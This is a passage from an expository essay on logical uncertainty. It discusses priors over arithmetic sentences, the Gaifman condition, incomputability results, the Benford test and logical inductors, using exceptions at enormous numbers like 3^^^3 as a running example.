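The answer was that a theory can match a frequency without determining whether φ holds in each case. For example, a theory might contain the rule that φ(x) holds exactly when F(x) or G(x) does, where F and G are new predicates about which nothing else is known. If each is true half the time, φ is true 75 percent of the time. More elaborate combinations come closer to 90 percent. With five such predicates, "A or B or C or (D and E)" is true with probability 29/32, about 90.6 percent. The answer included the caveat that simpler cases might still end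 up closer to 50 percent.

Suppose that, in the theory with F and G, the process is equally likely to start by drawing φ(x), F(x), G(x) or any of their negations. If it draws φ(x), F(x) or G(x) first, φ(x) is true. If it draws "not φ(x)" first, φ(x) is false. If it draws "not F(x)" or "not G(x)" first, φ(x) is true half the time. The probability that φ(x) is true is therefore 1/6 + 2/6 + 1/6 = 2/3, rather than 3/4. It is closer to a half because the process can settle φ(x) directly, before drawing anything about F(x) or G(x).

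### When simple numbers deserve special treatment

Steiner, who joined the discussion, thought the preference for simple numbers was often correct. Suppose the label is missing from exactly one of the first 10^100 odd numbers, and we know that someone has described that number in at most 100 bits. There are fewer than 2.6 × 10^30 such descriptions, which rules out nearly all of the 10^100 candidates. A number with a short name is therefore more likely to be the exception than a typical hundred-digit number. Steiner held that we are justified in looking for patterns because we know something about the length of the rule, and that a preference for simple numbers follows from this knowledge. He added that if the label applies to half of all numbers, the simplicity of a particular number has essentially no effect.

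Hahn answered that the workshop had been working on a different problem. Most proposals, including Demski's, can already do what he called generalization, which is learning "φ holds for all odd numbers" from its instances. The hard part was "specialization", which is going from a fact about a range to a belief about one member of it, particularly when that member also belongs to another sequence with a different frequency. He thought simplicity priors go wrong because they treat a huge pseudorandom number with a short description very differently from a random number of the same size.

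Whether a reasoner should expect exceptions at numbers with short names, such as c, depends on what produced the φ(n). If the φ(n) record outside noise, the noise is unrelated to how easily n can be named, so expecting exceptions at these numbers is a mistake. If someone wrote the rule down, the exceptions have to fall at numbers that a short text can specify.

The workshop's suggested repairs were meant for the first situation, and Hahn calls none of them a complete proposal. Christiano suggested choosing the coherent probabilities that maximize a quantity resembling entropy, with more weight on short sentences. Hahn thought it most promising to change what the reasoner learns. It would learn that a φ(i) drawn at random, with short ones drawn more often, is true with probability 90 percent, instead of learning that 90 percent of the φ(i) are true. Simple cases would then dominate the average,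 so half of them could not be false. However, the language cannot express the probabilities used in the draw without new symbols. A third idea was to compress the sequence and decide the compressed version by fair coin flips.

A commenter proposed the simplest repair, drawing every sentence in the pool equally often. The reply was that this gives up the preference for simple theories, which "defeats the whole point".

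Steiner's verdict applies to R and its exceptions, and to more than the labels someone has defined. If a law of arithmetic that a short program can check case by case ever fails, "the first number at which it fails" describes that number completely, and a program can find it by trying the cases in order. A law with a 200-bit checking program therefore cannot have its first exception at a number whose K(n) is much above 200 bits. This rules out a typical hundred-digit number, whose K(n) is about 330 bits, but not 3^^^3. The short name of a first exception may only restate the law, which gives a mathematician no hint of where to look. But Solomonoff's answer, in which doubt about the next case nearly vanishes at typical numbers and returns at a few simple ones, broadly fits what logic allows for the first failure of a short law.

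## Whether enough instances should make a general law certain

A mathematician who has checked many cases usually cares more about the law than about the next case. A method can predict the next label very well and still give the law probability 0, as Carnap's does. After N regular labels, his method gives the next one a probability of (N+1)/(N+2) of being regular. The probability that the first n labels are all regular is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × … × n/(n+1) = 1/(n+1). Since R implies that the first n labels are regular for every n, its probability is at most 1/(n+1) for every n, so it must be 0.

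Evidence cannot raise a probability of 0. After a thousand regular labels, this reasoner gives about even odds that the next thousand are all regular, but still gives R probability 0. Carnap accepted this. He held that people who rely on a law need it to hold only in the next few instances. For example, an engineer needs it to hold only for the particular bridge he wants to stand.

In the 1960s, the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka devised systems that give general laws a probability above zero. They spread probability first over the possible combinations of kinds of individual, then over the individuals. For the odd numbers there are three possibilities: all of them carry the label, none do, or both kinds occur. Suppose each possibility gets 1/3, and Carnap's method applies if both kinds occur. A run of n regular labels then has probability 1/3 from the first possibility and 1/3 × 1/(n+1)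 from the last. Given that run, the probability of R is (n+1)/(n+2), about 92 percent after ten labels and 99.9 percent after a thousand. The chance that the next label is irregular is 1/(n+2)², the same figure that Hutter reached by giving extra weight to the coin that always lands on 1.

This version still gives every E_N probability 0, because E_N describes one particular infinite labelling and Carnap's method gives each such labelling probability 0. If the fifth odd number lacks the label and the next billion have it, the reasoner still gives probability 0 to the fifth being the only exception.

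### The Gaifman condition

Haim Gaifman stated a condition in 1964 that links the probability of a law to the probabilities of its instances:

P(for all x, S(x)) = lim P(S(0) and S(1) and … and S(n)), as n grows without limit.

The left side cannot exceed the right, because the law implies every finite run of instances. The condition requires the two sides to be equal.

The Gaifman condition alone does not make a law certain after enough successful checks, though people often describe it that way. The law's prior must also be above zero. By Bayes' rule, the law's probability after n successes is its prior divided by the prior probability of those n successes. As n grows, this ratio approaches 1 only if the denominator falls to the law's prior, as the Gaifman condition requires, and that prior is above zero. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) prove in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive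 Logic* that these two requirements are necessary and sufficient. Carnap's method meets the Gaifman condition for R because R's prior and the limit of the denominator are both 0, but it never learns R. The version of Hintikka's system above gives both the value 1/3, so it does learn R.

If a prior gives R a probability of 0.3, and the probability of a run of regular labels levels off at 0.4 as the run lengthens, confidence in R rises towards 0.3/0.4, or 75 percent, but no further.

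### An exception beyond every ordinary number

A long enough run rules out each E_N, so the missing 0.1 is the probability that R is false even though every ordinary odd number carries the label. The usual axioms of arithmetic do not exclude this, although it sounds like a contradiction.

A model of some axioms is a structure in which they are all true. Yuan cites a theorem that coherent probabilities amount to picking a model at random, so that a sentence's probability is the chance that it is true in the model picked. A coherent reasoner who accepts Peano's axioms, the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers, is in effect unsure which model of those axioms is the "true" natural numbers. There are many such models, and some contain nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every number one can reach by counting up from 0.

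We can use the exception patterns to show that such a number can hold the only exception. We introduce a new name, c, and an infinite list of sentences: the odd number 2c + 1 lacks the label, every other odd number has it, 1 has it, 3 has it, 5 has it, and so on. Any finite part of this list is true if c is a large enough ordinary number N and the labels follow E_N. By the compactness theorem of first-order logic, a list of sentences has a model if each finite part of it has one, so the whole list has a model. In that model c is larger than every ordinary number, so no run of ordinary checks will reach the exception.

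Hutter and colleagues describe a simple example of such a structure, in a language without addition or multiplication. The numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on are followed by a second row of numbers that is endless in both directions. A property holds everywhere except at one number in the second row. A reasoner who is sure of this structure gives probability 1 to each instance of the law for 0, 1, 2 and so on, but probability 0 to the law itself.

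Demski's prior also leaves room for such exceptions, and he conceded that arbitrarily many instances do not bring a law's probability to 1. The reason can be seen in a sentence about proofs, each of which can be coded as a number. The sentence says that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from Peano's axioms, that the label is missing at 2c + 1, where c is the smallest such number, and that every other odd number has the label. If the axioms are consistent, no ordinary number codes such a proof, and the axioms prove this for each ordinary number separately, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem they cannot prove it for all numbers at once.

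The claim is therefore consistent with the axioms, even though it implies that 1, 3, 5 and every other ordinary odd number carry the label. If it takes 1,000 bits to state, Demski's prior gives it a probability of at least 2^−1000, which is enough to keep R short of certainty for ever. Like E_(3^^^3), the claim briefly describes a very remote exception, but its description fits no ordinary number.

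A reasoner can remove this particular doubt by accepting a new axiom. As Yuan notes, someone who comes to believe that Peano's axioms are consistent rules out the models in which they are inconsistent. But one can then write the same sort of claim about proofs from the enlarged axioms, and Gödel's theorem applies to those too.

### The case for the condition

When people say that every odd number carries the label, they mean only 1, 3, 5 and so on. Mercier and colleagues show that this reading implies the Gaifman condition. Suppose every structure the reasoner considers has the same individuals, and the language has a name for each of them. Then the law fails only if some named instance fails, so its probability must equal the limit, as runs of instances get longer, of the probability that every instance in the run holds.

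They also give several reasons for thinking of individuals in this way. An empiricist may hold that no uncertainty should remain after every observation has been made. Someone with more practical aims may accept that other individuals exist but want a theory only for those we could encounter. Both reasons apply easily to Steiner's robot, which will never encounter a nonstandard number.

Hutter and colleagues want a prior to respect what the reasoner already knows, agree with ordinary deduction when every probability is 0 or 1, and allow Bayesian learning in which general laws can become almost certain. They turn these requirements into two technical conditions. One is Gaifman's, and the other requires every sentence that could be true to have a positive probability. They name this one after the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, who connected zero probability with impossibility.

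If "could be true" means "true in some model", every consistent sentence must get positive probability, including the claim that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1. The Gaifman condition gives that claim probability 0, because the axioms refute each ordinary instance of it. So in arithmetic, no prior can meet both demands. Demski's prior gives every consistent sentence positive probability, so it violates the Gaifman condition. Hutter and colleagues choose a weaker demand, which covers only sentences that are true in some *separating* structure. In such a structure, two functions that differ must differ at something the language can name. For the labels, this means that every exception occurs at a number with a name.

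They then prove that some prior meets both conditions whenever the language has countably many symbols. The construction is short:

1. List all the sentences that are true in at least one separating structure.
2. For the sentence at position i, choose one separating structure in which it is true, and give that structure the weight 1/(i(i+1)).
3. Let the probability of any sentence be the total weight of the chosen structures in which it is true.

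The weights add up to 1. Every sentence on the list gets a positive probability from its own structure, and exceptions without names get probability zero. They also prove that a prior can learn every law that is true in some separating structure if and only if it meets the two conditions. Such a prior gives each E_N a positive probability, unlike the version of Hintikka's system above, so it can also learn that the fifth odd number is the only exception.

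The construction does not fix the order of the list. If R is at position 1,000 and E_(3^^^3) is at position 10,000, R's structure has a weight of about one in a million and E_(3^^^3)'s has about a hundredth of that, so the odds are about 100 to 1 in favor of R. Swapping the positions reverses these odds, and the theorem holds for either order. Learning in the limit is therefore compatible with any finite odds between R and a given late exception.

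Hutter and colleagues also consider priors that don't meet these conditions. If every labelling has equal weight, the reasoner is certain from the start that an exception exists somewhere, and no number of regular labels will change this. They conclude that a designer must include general laws when building a prior, even one meant only for predicting the next case. This conclusion is too strong for a single property, because Carnap's method predicts the next label well even though it gives R probability 0.

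If the language has an operator that turns a description such as "the odd number that lacks the label" into a name, then a nonstandard exception gets a name too, and the structure with the second row of numbers counts as separating. The guarantee of learning then fails for laws about numbers. Hutter and colleagues leave the operator out and remark that sentences can always be rephrased without it.

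### What the condition costs

No program can carry out step 1 of the construction, because no general method decides which sentences are true in some separating structure. Hutter and colleagues describe how an agent might use their prior, but they call the agent fictitious and leave open how to approximate its incomputable steps.

A deeper obstacle arises in arithmetic for a coherent reasoner who accepts Peano's axioms and meets the Gaifman condition. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, a calculation can verify each case, so each case is a theorem and has probability 1, as does every finite run of cases. By the Gaifman condition, the conjecture itself then has probability 1 before the reasoner has checked anything. If the conjecture is false, the axioms prove a counterexample, so the conjecture has probability 0.

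Mercier and colleagues repeat this step for sentences with more and more alternations of "for all" and "there is", until probability matches truth for every sentence of arithmetic. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth, so no formula can define these probabilities either. A coherent reasoner who meets the condition has no logical uncertainty left about arithmetic, so the condition is useless for the mathematician with an unproved conjecture.

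The label is less of a problem, since no axiom determines it. Gaifman and Snir showed in 1982 that, under the condition, the probabilities of statements about particular labels determine all the others, so they counted a prior as definable if its values for those statements are definable. In the version of Hintikka's system above, these values are fractions that a computer can calculate immediately. Mercier and colleagues object that this leaves out the arithmetical sentences, which were the reason for wanting a rich language. The objection is fair for science as a whole but is weaker for Steiner's puzzle, which is mainly about particular labels.

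Giving up the Gaifman condition helps somewhat. Mercier and colleagues go through all sentences in a fixed order, adding each one unless the axioms and the earlier choices refute it, in which case they add its negation. This is much like Demski's process without the random draws. Each run gives every sentence probability 0 or 1, and mixing several runs produces a prior that can learn from evidence. A computer can approach these probabilities in the limit, but there is never a way to tell how close the current estimate is, or whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues consider such a prior useless in practice, and compare it unfavourably with large-sample statistics, where one usually knows how fast the estimates improve. A fully computable prior of this kind does not exist, so the Gaifman condition is not the only obstacle to computing coherent probabilities.

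### What a computable method must give up

A reasoner with limited time revises its probabilities as it calculates, so one might require only that its probability for a true law approach 1 as it checks more cases. Will Sawin and Abram Demski studied this weaker requirement at a workshop in July 2013.

The result concerns two kinds of statement. Goldbach's conjecture is a plain "for all" statement, because each case can be checked by a finite calculation. The twin prime conjecture has the form "for all x there is a y", since it says that for every number there is a larger prime p such that p + 2 is also prime. A failed search for y doesn't disprove such a statement, because y might be larger than any number checked. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), if a method has some plausible coherence properties and its probability for every true plain "for all" statement approaches 1, it will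 also give some short, true "for all, there is" statements limiting probabilities as close to 0 as one likes. The technical report's title specifies that the method is computable.

A sentence about its own probability shows how this happens. The argument below is a reconstruction and uses three assumptions, where P_n(A) is the probability that the method gives to sentence A at stage n:

- A computer can calculate P_n(A) for any A and n.
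- If A is a true "for all" statement whose cases one can check, P_n(A) approaches 1.
- If P_n(A) approaches 1 and A provably contradicts B, then P_n(B) approaches 0.

Let G be the sentence "for every stage m there is a later stage n at which P_n(G) is below one in a million". Gödel's technique for self-reference lets us write such a sentence in arithmetic. Suppose G is false. Then after some stage m, the probability of G never again drops below one in a million. That is a true "for all" statement with checkable cases, so the method's probability for it approaches 1. But the statement contradicts G, so the probability of G approaches 0 and must drop below one in a million after stage m, which contradicts the statement. G is therefore true, and its probability falls below one in a million infinitely often. If the probability settles anywhere, it settles at one in a million or less. Replacing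 one in a million with a smaller number gives another true sentence, whose probability can settle only at or below that number.

G is artificial, but exceptions that keep returning can cause a similar difficulty. Suppose exceptions recur forever, with each gap vastly longer than the one before. The statement "There are infinitely many exceptions" is then true, and it has the same form as the twin prime conjecture. During every gap, an enormous number of checks find no counterexample to the false claim that the last exception has passed. A method that quickly comes to trust unbroken runs may spend nearly all its time believing this claim.

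### Whether any method can become certain

A very simple program can still become certain, in the limit, of every true law whose cases can be checked. It gives a law probability 0 once it has found a counterexample, and probability 1 − 1/(n+2) as long as the first n cases have all passed, so the probability of a true law approaches 1 as n grows. The program doesn't handle other kinds of sentence, and its probability for a law that first fails at 3^^^3 would rise almost to 1 before it found the counterexample.

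The negative claim is correct if we also want the probabilities of all arithmetical sentences to settle at coherent values, with probability 1 for Peano's axioms. Suppose a computable method did this and its probability for every true law with checkable cases also approached 1. We could then build a complete list of accepted sentences by going through the sentences in order and accepting either each sentence or its negation, always choosing a side with positive probability given what we have accepted so far. A computer can do this by guessing from the current values of P_n. It keeps each guess until the probability of that side, given the earlier choices, falls below a third, so it changes its mind about each sentence only finitely often. The finished list is consistent and includes every true law with checkable cases, because the negations of those laws have probability 0.

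Let H be the sentence "from some stage on, the computer always guesses that H is rejected". If the list contains H, the guesses eventually stay at "accepted". That is a true law with checkable cases, so the list also contains this law, which contradicts H. If the list does not contain H, the guesses eventually stay at "rejected". That is also a true law with checkable cases, so the list contains it, and since it implies H, the list must contain H. Both cases are impossible, so no such method exists.

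A designer therefore has to give up computability, coherent limits or certainty about some true laws. Hutter and colleagues give up computability. Logical inductors, which revise their probabilities like market prices, and approximations to Demski's prior both have coherent limits, so both must leave some true laws uncertain.

### Predicting the next label without certainty about the law

Giving up certainty about some laws makes little difference to predicting labels. Under any coherent prior, the probability that the next label is regular after n regular labels is the probability of a run of n + 1 regular labels divided by that of a run of n. If these run probabilities level off at any value above zero, the ratio approaches 1, whether or not that value equals the prior of R.

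In the earlier example, R has probability 0.3 and the probability of a run levels off at 0.4. Once the run is long enough that its probability is 0.4004, the reasoner is at least 99.9 percent sure that the next label is regular, and just as sure that the next 3^^^3 labels all are, because a run of any finite length has a probability of at least 0.4. Yet she is only about 75 percent confident in R. Nearly all of her remaining doubt concerns nonstandard numbers, and checking labels cannot resolve it.

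The Gaifman condition also does not settle the dispute over late exceptions. The invented prior in which R and E_(3^^^3) are equally likely meets the condition for R, because all its exceptions fall at ordinary numbers. Yet after the first 3^^^3 labels, it makes a regular and an irregular next label equally probable. Demski's prior violates the condition, but if the defender's estimate is right, it makes an irregular label at that point very improbable.

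## Learning patterns without a fixed prior

The methods above mostly start with a fixed set of weights and learn by ruling out possibilities. From 2015, Scott Garrabrant and several co-authors at and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked on an alternative in which many predictors, each with limited computing time, compete to guess truths not yet proved. Predictors gain influence by being right.

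### The first digit of 3^^^3

We will probably never know the first digit of 3^^^3, but we can make a sensible guess. In many naturally occurring collections of numbers, the first digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), a pattern called Benford's law. About 30 percent of such numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. The powers of 3 provably follow this law, and 3^^^3 is a power of 3.

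*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) made this guess a minimum standard for any fast method. The paper uses the sequence 3^3, 3^^3, 3^^^3 and so on, with one more arrow each time. A method passes the test if its probability for "the nth number begins with 1" approaches log₁₀ 2, about 0.30103, as n grows. The method must answer within a time limit that depends on the sentence's place in a fixed list, so it cannot wait for a proof. Treating log₁₀ 2 as the right answer assumes that no fast program can tell these first digits from the tosses of a suitably biased coin.

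A programmer could pass the test by writing 0.30103 into the code, so the test also has a general version. In this version, a method's probabilities must approach p on every set of sentences that looks like the tosses of a coin with bias p. Each sentence in such a set can be proved or disproved, and a program can recognize the members within the time allowed. In any subset that a k-bit program finds, the fraction of true sentences among the first m members must also be within c × k × √(log log m)/√m of p, where c is some constant. Real coin tosses stay within this limit with probability 1.

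Their algorithm passes the general test by using short programs to evaluate each candidate probability P for a sentence. It considers every short, fast program Y that picks out a class containing the sentence, and treats each Y as a possible objection to P. It then looks for the best reply to Y, which is another program X that picks out its own class. A reply is good if X is short and P is close to the share of truths among the sentences in both classes that have been proved or refuted so far. The algorithm outputs the P whose strongest objection has the best reply.

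If a computation can settle each label and all of them are regular, the labels behave like tosses of a coin that always lands the same way, so the algorithm's probabilities approach 1. They still approach 1 if there is a single exception, even one that comes after 3^^^3 regular labels, because it changes the frequency among m labels by at most 1/m, which the definition allows once c is large enough. The theorem does not restrict the algorithm's guess at the exception itself.

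The algorithm assigns each sentence a probability based on the classes it belongs to, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the probabilities of different sentences are consistent with each other. Garrabrant and colleagues left open whether any method can pass the general test and also converge to coherent probabilities.

### Noticing connections before proving them

Garrabrant and colleagues approached the problem from the other side in *Inductive Coherence*. They wanted the approximations to a coherent prior to respect logical connections early, rather than only after finding the proofs. Let M_n(A) be the probability of sentence A at stage n, and call a sequence of sentences quickly computable if a program can write down the nth one in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An approximation is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

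1. The probability of a contradiction tends to 0.
2. If each sentence in a quickly computable sequence provably implies the next, then M_n of the nth sentence settles down to some value.
3. If A_n, B_n and C_n come from quickly computable sequences and exactly one of the three is provably true for each n, then M_n(A_n) + M_n(B_n) + M_n(C_n) tends to 1.

The proofs of these connections may be far too long for the reasoner to find by stage n, but it still has to learn the pattern.

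The conditions imply that M_n(E_n) tends to 0, because the single-exception patterns exclude one another and are easy to write down. Each claim of the form "one of the patterns up to E_n is true" implies the next, so by the second condition its probability settles at some value p as n grows. For large n, "one of the patterns before E_n is true" then has a probability of about p, and "none of the patterns up to E_n is true" has a probability of about 1 − p. E_n is the only other possibility, so by the third condition its probability is close to zero. This holds however short the name of n is, but the argument gives no bound on how large n must be.

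The proposed method modifies Demski's process to draw random programs instead of random sentences, with shorter programs more likely. It treats each program's output as a possibly infinite list of sentences. If the whole list is consistent with the theory so far, the process adds it; otherwise, it discards the list. One short program can determine all the labels at once, even if no single sentence in the language states the rule.

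### A mixture that never learns from a run

In *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, the LessWrong user cousin_it (2018) kept a single prior and returned to the scheme that Demski had set aside, in which a prior over bits covers the numbered sentences of arithmetic. A computer searches through all proofs in order of length. Whenever it proves or refutes sentence N, the reasoner updates Solomonoff's prior on the Nth bit. cousin_it expected the prior to pick up every computable regularity in what is provable, long before the search reached the proofs.

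In the comments, Vanessa Kosoy asked what theorem supported this. The result Kosoy knew of covers subsequences that follow a deterministic rule. But nobody had shown that if a rule makes two future bits equal, the prior gives both the same probability beforehand. cousin_it retracted the claim and then found that a mixture of hypotheses can fail to learn a very simple regularity.

For any prior P over bits, we can construct a sequence in which every even-numbered bit is 1 and every odd-numbered bit is whichever value P makes less likely. A second prior, H, assigns probability 1 to the correct value of each odd-numbered bit and probability 1/2 to each value of the even-numbered bits. P and H each get a weight of 1/2.

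- On each odd bit, H is certain of the right value and P gives it at most 1/2, so the odds of H against P at least double.
- On each even bit, H gives the right value 1/2 and P gives it at most 1, so the odds fall by half at most.

P therefore never outweighs H. Just before each even bit, H has at least twice the weight of P, so the mixture gives another 1 a probability of at most 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3, even after 3^^^3 ones in a row at the even places. This is close to the toss-up the objector described in 2013, and it happens without any late exception in the prior.

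Garrabrant replied that this can count against Bayesian updating only where the prior gives the actual sequence probability 0. Arithmetic is such a case for Solomonoff's prior. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains that as a reasoner conditions this prior on more and more of Peano's axioms, their joint prior probability shrinks to zero, and the conditional probabilities may then not be well-behaved. If the joint probability did not shrink to zero, a computer could use random sampling to produce a complete, consistent extension of the axioms with positive probability, which is known to be impossible.

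Nobody in the discussion proved that Solomonoff's prior fails the way the mixture does. cousin_it said a similar failure with computable hypotheses would be surprising, but had no proof either way.

Wei Dai raised a more practical objection. A short program could search all proofs up to length 10^100 and print 1 for each sentence proved, 0 for each one refuted and a random bit for the rest. It would correctly predict every bit the reasoner is ever likely to see. After updating, the prior would put almost all its weight on programs like this, which are useless for guessing what a reasoner can't yet prove. These programs also resemble late exceptions, because each matches the theorems up to an enormous bound that has a short description, then stops matching them.

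cousin_it suggested a prior that rewards fast programs, such as one that charges for a program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. This would count against Wei Dai's program, but it does little to separate R from E_(3^^^3). Any program that prints the labels in order needs at least 3^^^3 steps to reach the exception, and the program for R needs about as many to get to the same place.

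The mixture fails because Bayes' rule scores each hypothesis on every bit. H gains so much weight from the odd bits that it can keep that weight however long it is wrong about the even ones. A predictor that knows only about the even bits would also have to guess the odd ones, and would lose all the weight it had gained. In Garrabrant's framework, a predictor can show that it is accurate on part of the sequence without predicting the rest.

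### Prices instead of a prior

Logical induction turns this idea into a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner posts a price for every sentence each day, and a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75 percent. A "day" is a stage of the calculation, and the reasoner may use more computing time on each successive day.

A deductive process produces a finite list of proved sentences each day, and each list includes all the earlier ones. For example, the list on day n could be all theorems of arithmetic with proofs of at most n characters. An assignment of truth values is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence on that day's list true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". As in Eisenstat's prior, this basic check ignores the structure inside a "for all" statement.

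A trader buys and sells shares each day. It sees the day's number and all prices so far, and must choose its strategy for day n within a time bounded by a fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if the plausible values of its holdings have a fixed lower bound but no upper bound. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. Before the statement is proved, the trader has risked a limited sum. Afterwards it gains 50 cents a day without risk, so it exploits the market.

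The logical induction criterion is that no such trader exploits the market, and a sequence of prices that meets it is a logical inductor.

Garrabrant and colleagues prevent paradoxes by requiring every order to change continuously with the prices. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Without the rule, traders could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any price from 50 cents up, so they would trade at every price. Because orders must change continuously, a trader who buys at one price and sells at a higher one must do neither at some price in between.

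"Logical Induction" also proves that a computer can produce such prices. Its algorithm lists all efficient traders and runs more of them each day. It scales down each trader's orders so that the trader can never lose more than a budget of b dollars in any plausible assignment, and it gives the kth trader with this budget a weight of 2^(−k−b). It then combines the orders and searches for prices at which the combination can gain at most 2^−n dollars on day n, whatever the truth turns out to be. These gains add up to at most $1 over all days. If any single trader could make unlimited profits, the combination could too, so no trader can.

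### What the theorems guarantee about labels

Suppose a slow program decides whether each number carries the label, and every odd number does. Each statement that a particular odd number carries the label is then a theorem, because running the program proves it, though the proof of the nth statement may be far out of reach on day n. By the provability induction theorem, if an efficient program can write down a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1. The argument uses a trader who starts with $1, buys a share whenever this price is below 1 − ε, waits until that share's theorem is proved, and repeats. If the price were that low infinitely often, the trader would make at least ε each time.

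This does not require a proof of the general law. If the axioms prove every regular label but not R, the price of the next label tends to 1, while the price of R converges to a value below 1. The limit for R follows from another theorem, non-dogmatism, under which a sentence's limiting price is below 1 unless the axioms prove the sentence and above 0 unless they refute it.

The trader in that proof spends 50 cents on a share in the sentence when the price falls below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it falls below 1/4, and so on. If the price fell to zero, the trader would buy infinitely many shares for at most $1. Its possible profit would then be unlimited, as long as the sentence might be true.

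The case in which no axiom determines the labels is closer to Steiner's puzzle. Here the Occam bounds quantify non-dogmatism. If the axioms do not refute a sentence, its limiting price is at least C × 2^−κ, where κ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a positive constant. R and E_(3^^^3) therefore each have a minimum price, but as with Eisenstat's prior, these minimums do not determine the odds between R and E_(3^^^3).

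A logical inductor also learns that these patterns exclude each other. The claim "R and E_n are both true" is refutable for every n and easy to write down, so the probability it gets on day n tends to 0, even though the basic check treats R as a single unit. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, logical inductors are also inductively coherent, so the probability of E_n on day n tends to 0. The probability of R does not, so the odds of R against E_n on day n tend to infinity. A process with a weak consistency check can keep these odds at one to one forever.

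Exceptions at numbers with short names keep the extra probability they have under Solomonoff's prior. Let each odd number's label be a new symbol that the axioms do not mention. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's limiting probability for any finite string of labels is greater than a fixed fraction of the string's probability under Solomonoff's prior. After n regular labels, the limiting probability of an irregular one is therefore at least a fixed fraction of 2^−K(n). At n = 3^^^3, this bound is again roughly 1 in 34 million, multiplied by an unknown constant. The true probability may be higher, since they also prove that, for any factor, some strings are more probable under the inductor than under Solomonoff's prior by at least that factor.

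The theorem on pseudorandom frequencies covers sequences of sentences that proof can settle but whose truth values no efficient trader can distinguish from tosses of a biased coin. If the coin comes up true with probability p, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to p. For very distant digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" should approach 0.1. In the workshop's problem of nine tenths, Demski's process tended towards 0.5 at numbers with short names. A logical inductor's prices along a sequence of such numbers would tend to 0.9, as long as traders cannot find a better rule.

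Garrabrant and colleagues also give an example in which a long run of true sentences is a poor guide. The first sentence says that a certain remote digit of pi is even. The next 10 are all true exactly when a second digit is even, the next 100 when a third is, and so on, with each digit far harder to calculate than the one before. A billion sentences in a row can therefore be true because a single digit is even. A reasoner who gives each of them a probability of 50 percent looks badly calibrated but is right to do so, and the logical inductor does the same if these digits are as unpredictable as they seem. Traders cannot profit from the run while it lasts, because the digit that determines it takes too long to compute.

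### One exception at 3^^^3

A real exception after the first 3^^^3 odd numbers would not change any of these limits. If we replace the one false sentence in the sequence with "1 = 1", every sentence is a theorem, and provability induction applies to the altered sequence. The two sequences differ on only one day, so the price also tends to 1 in the original sequence. The reasoner could be 99.999 percent sure of a regular label on the day of the exception and still satisfy the criterion.

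The same label can come early in another sequence. One such sequence starts with the odd number that comes right after the first 3^3 odd numbers, then takes the one after the first 3^^3, then the one after the first 3^^^3, and so on with one more arrow each time. The exception is third in this sequence. A program can quickly list the sentences that give these numbers' labels, because it only has to write the numbers' names in arrow notation. Whether the exception comes late therefore depends on how the cases are listed. The theorems apply to every efficient list, but none of them constrains the probability assigned to its third member.

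The criterion is even more permissive about early mistakes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after its prices are changed on finitely many days. We could set every price to 50 cents for the first 3^^^3 days and still satisfy the criterion. The criterion therefore allows the objector's toss-up, along with much worse predictions. Only a particular algorithm or a stronger criterion could rule out the toss-up.

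### How long learning takes

A logical inductor learns a pattern in a "timely manner" if, for any margin of error, the price of the nth sentence on day n stays within that margin after some day N. The definition sets no limit on how large N can be.

No program can take any sentence and any ε and calculate a day after which the sentence's price is always above 1 − ε if the sentence is a theorem. Such a program would let us decide whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches at once. One would look for a proof, and the other for an ε for which the price is at or below 1 − ε after the calculated day. If the sentence is not a theorem, non-dogmatism guarantees that the second search succeeds. But no program can decide provability for theories that describe computation.

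For a single pattern, the construction allows a more definite calculation, though Garrabrant and colleagues do not carry it out. The combined orders can never gain more than $1, and the budgets limit the traders' total losses to $2. The kth trader with a budget of b dollars can therefore never gain more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.

Suppose the deductive process announces one label a day, all of them regular. A trader starts with $1 and stakes all its money on the next label whenever the price is 90 cents or less, tapering off its orders just above that price. Each full stake multiplies its money by at least 10/9. If this trader is 20th on the list and has a budget of $2, it can gain at most about 12.6 million dollars, so it can make at most 155 full stakes. From day 20 on, the price of the next label is therefore 90 cents or less on at most 155 days.

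This resembles the earlier result for a Bayesian who gives R a prior of 2^−45, where at most 296 labels can have a probability of 90 percent or less. But a useful trader may be much further down the list. If the list is ordered by program length, a 45-bit trader may be at about position 2^45, which raises the limit to roughly 230 trillion days. Here too, one of those days could come right after the first 3^^^3 labels.

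The calculation also depends on quick feedback. Suppose the proof of the nth label arrives only on day 2^n. Money staked on day 20 then comes back on day 1,048,576, and the next stake is tied up until day 2^1,048,576. This trader cannot correct any prices while it waits. Making its 155 stakes might take a number of days given by a tower of exponents more than 150 levels high. A cleverer trader would do better, but even this simple case shows that "eventually" can mean an extremely long time when proofs come slowly.

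No one could run the algorithm for long, either, because it finds each day's prices by trying possible sets of prices until one works. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### Two traders who disagree once

In the market, traders who keep making wrong bets lose influence. A trader who bets on an exception at every number with a short name can lose only its budget, and after enough wrong bets it has no money left to move the price. In the mixture of P and H, by contrast, H could keep mispredicting the even bits without ever losing influence.

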